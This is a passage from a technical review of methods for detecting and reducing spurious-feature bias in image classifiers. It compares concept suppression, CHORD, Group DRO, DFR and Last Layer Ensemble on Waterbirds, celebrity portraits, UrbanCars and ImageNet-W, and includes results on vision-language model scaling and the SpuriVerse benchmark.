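½ · (A + R)

where A is the net share of missed waterbirds to which the calculation adds the concept, and R is the net share of false waterbirds from which it removes the concept. The method suppresses every concept with a score above 0.55.

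The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs. As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Original network | Biased concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Celebrity portraits | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The gains are 17.9 and 10.4 percentage points. The control is convincing for Waterbirds but less so for the portraits, where the results of random suppression varied widely between runs. Methods that retrain the network using group labels do much better, typically exceeding 80% on both datasets.

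For coloured digits, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the concepts. The researchers suggest that the network's concepts mixed colour with shape, so removing one damaged the other.

The score also assumes that a misclassified waterbird image still shows enough of the bird. If the bird is blurred, the calculation might add feathers as well as water, and a core feature would get a high score. Something similar may have happened with the portraits, where one of the suppressed concepts for people who were not blond showed only dark hair, the feature the network was supposed to use.

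### Checking one network's features against others

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce CHORD, a method that uses several pretrained encoders to find the images that a biased network handles badly. A background that is hard to separate from a bird in one encoder's embeddings may be easy to separate in another's.

The method calculates each class's average embedding under each encoder. An image counts as an outlier if its embedding is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. Each encoder thus divides every class into typical images and outliers, without anyone naming the feature responsible.

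The method then tests each division in the embeddings of the network it is correcting. It shrinks the values that differ between typical images and outliers, and checks which of the network's own outliers move back to their correct class. The images that move back probably contain a misleading feature. Finally, it retrains the last layer on batches that are half these images and half typical ones. The other encoders are not needed after training.

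| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% |

CHORD matches the worst-group accuracy of the older methods without the labels they use. Its lead over DFR and Group DRO is too small to mean much, since its results varied by about half a point when only the last layer's training changed. CHORD also lowered average accuracy on the portraits from 95.6% to 90.8%.

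Most of the improvement on the portraits came from the network's own embeddings, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% without any other encoder. When the researchers replaced the divisions from all six other encoders with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.3%. The other encoders therefore contribute useful information, and the method's test does not filter out all bad divisions.

CHORD can only work if the original network has learned the core features, because it never changes the earlier layers. It also relies on validation images for the whole correction. Delzer and Bender point out that studies of this kind often use validation sets with plenty of images from the small groups. CHORD might do much worse if the validation set had only two images from each small group.

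### Two shortcuts in one picture

Each test so far has had one designated superficial feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

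The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls, compared with accuracy in the training proportions, when one or both features disagree with the car.

| Method | Labels used in training | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
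| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Correcting for one feature made the network more sensitive to the other. Balancing the backgrounds removes their correlation with the label, but a cow still indicates a country car 95% of the time, so a network that can no longer use the background is more likely to rely on the cow. Still, accuracy on pictures where both features conflicted with the label improved in every row.

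Helper methods have a further problem: their effect can depend on how long the helper trains, because networks learn the background and the object at different times. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. When Just Train Twice used a helper trained for one pass, sensitivity to the background fell and sensitivity to the object rose. When the helper trained for two passes, the opposite happened.

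### A watermark on cartons

The same researchers found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet: many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre. To test its effect, they created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. CLIP models, which had not trained on ImageNet but had some watermarked cartons among their web images, also improved on cartons by 12 to 16 points.

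The rise for cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop in accuracy. Averaged over all images, the ResNet-50's probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Many of the new mistakes must therefore have had another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object.

Training on images with borrowed textures, a common remedy for texture preference, widened the rise for cartons from 30 to 36 points in a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer. The researchers take this as another case where correcting one bias worsens a different one. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three images, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

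Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as a changed background or an added watermark. Another small classifier estimates which edit a new image resembles and combines the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, the three drops in accuracy shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Engineers need no labels for individual images, but they need to know which features to edit. The test images contained the same kinds of changes as the training edits.

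### Whether larger models avoid the problem

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, including many versions of CLIP, without further training. It compared each model's ImageNet accuracy with its worst-group accuracy on celebrity portraits, where gender was the superficial feature, and on UrbanCars.

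They used Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, portraits | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On UrbanCars, model size no longer predicted robustness, and ImageNet accuracy predicted it only weakly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

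Among models that differed only in the size of the image network, the larger versions had worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars that was 4.2 points lower on average. But accuracy rose in 12 of the comparisons and fell in 13, so size had no consistent effect. The choice of prompts also mattered somewhat. With a larger set, the correlation between size and robustness on UrbanCars was 0.19.

The researchers attribute the weaker correlations to the combination of two biases. But the portraits and the cars differ in many other ways, so comparing groups within UrbanCars is a better test. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both agreed with the car, 0.49 when only the background disagreed, 0.25 when only the object disagreed and 0.16 when both did. A misleading object alone accounts for most of the decline, which suggests that the kind of feature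 matters at least as much as the number.

Training data were a more reliable predictor. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to filtering alone, but the comparison can't establish that because the two sets of models also had different architectures.

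### Mistakes collected from real questions

UrbanCars contains two biases that researchers chose. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected biases from GPT-4o's mistakes on questions about images. They began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered incorrectly. They used GPT-4o to flag mistakes possibly caused by a misleading feature, and people accepted 194 of them. In one example, an umbrella led to the answer "rainy" although the sun was visible.

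For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature. That threshold is a difference of only three images out of ten, so some cases may have passed by chance.

In 37.1% of the cases, the most conspicuous object misled the model, for example by drawing attention away from someone in a corner. In another 33.1%, the model was misled by an object that often occurs with the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. The remaining categories were background context, physical properties such as texture, resemblance between objects, and spatial relationships. Some of these fit the definition of a spurious feature only loosely. For example, a model that mistakes a mannequin for a person may simply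 have failed to tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows three of them, with chance at 40.7% for every column.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

No model exceeded 37.9% on the original questions. Scores below chance are not very surprising here, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had got wrong, and other models probably make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, and the best score on them was 51.5%. These scores are from mid-2025 and don't show how newer models would do.

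Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the unseen correlations rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original questions, and to 78.4% after training on generated images.

The study concludes that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading features. But the most obvious answer was wrong in all of these training questions, so the model may have learned to avoid obvious answers instead. The 14% fall in its overall performance is consistent with either explanation. The test was also small, with only about 25 original questions.

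### When there is no correlation to remove

Reweighting can't correct the classifier trained on the balanced collection, where each combination of bird and background has 250 photographs but the classifier still scores birds higher on water. The formula for the fixed weights would count every photograph twice, leaving their relative importance unchanged. Group DRO would change the weights only if one group had a higher loss. Retraining the last layer on balanced data might weaken a bias learned earlier from other pictures, but only if that bias raises the loss on the new ones. According to the theory of feature contamination, a network learns background features even from balanced data.

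A biased helper model makes results worse when no superficial feature predicts the label. Learning from Failure did far worse than ordinary training on the coloured digits when colour and label were uncorrelated.

The remedies that could work change the feature while keeping the label the same, which engineers can do directly by editing the training images. Li, Evtimov and colleagues added watermarks at random while retraining a ResNet-50's last layer, and the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-W shrank from 25.4 to 5.8 points. This remedy doesn't use the correlation between watermarks and one ImageNet class. CFKD could find suitable edits for a feature that nobody suspects, since it searches for any change that alters the network's prediction without altering the object.

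P-ClArC and RR-ClArC could also work, because they find a feature's direction by comparing images with and without the feature within a single class. The feature doesn't have to be more common in one class than another. Delzer and Bender tested these two methods and CFKD only on features that correlated with the label, so the effect of all three on uncorrelated features is still unknown.

All these methods could make a classifier less accurate if the feature they teach it to ignore is a suppressor, such as the sky in the lighting example. Engineers could avoid this by varying the light on the whole scene in the training images, not just the sky.
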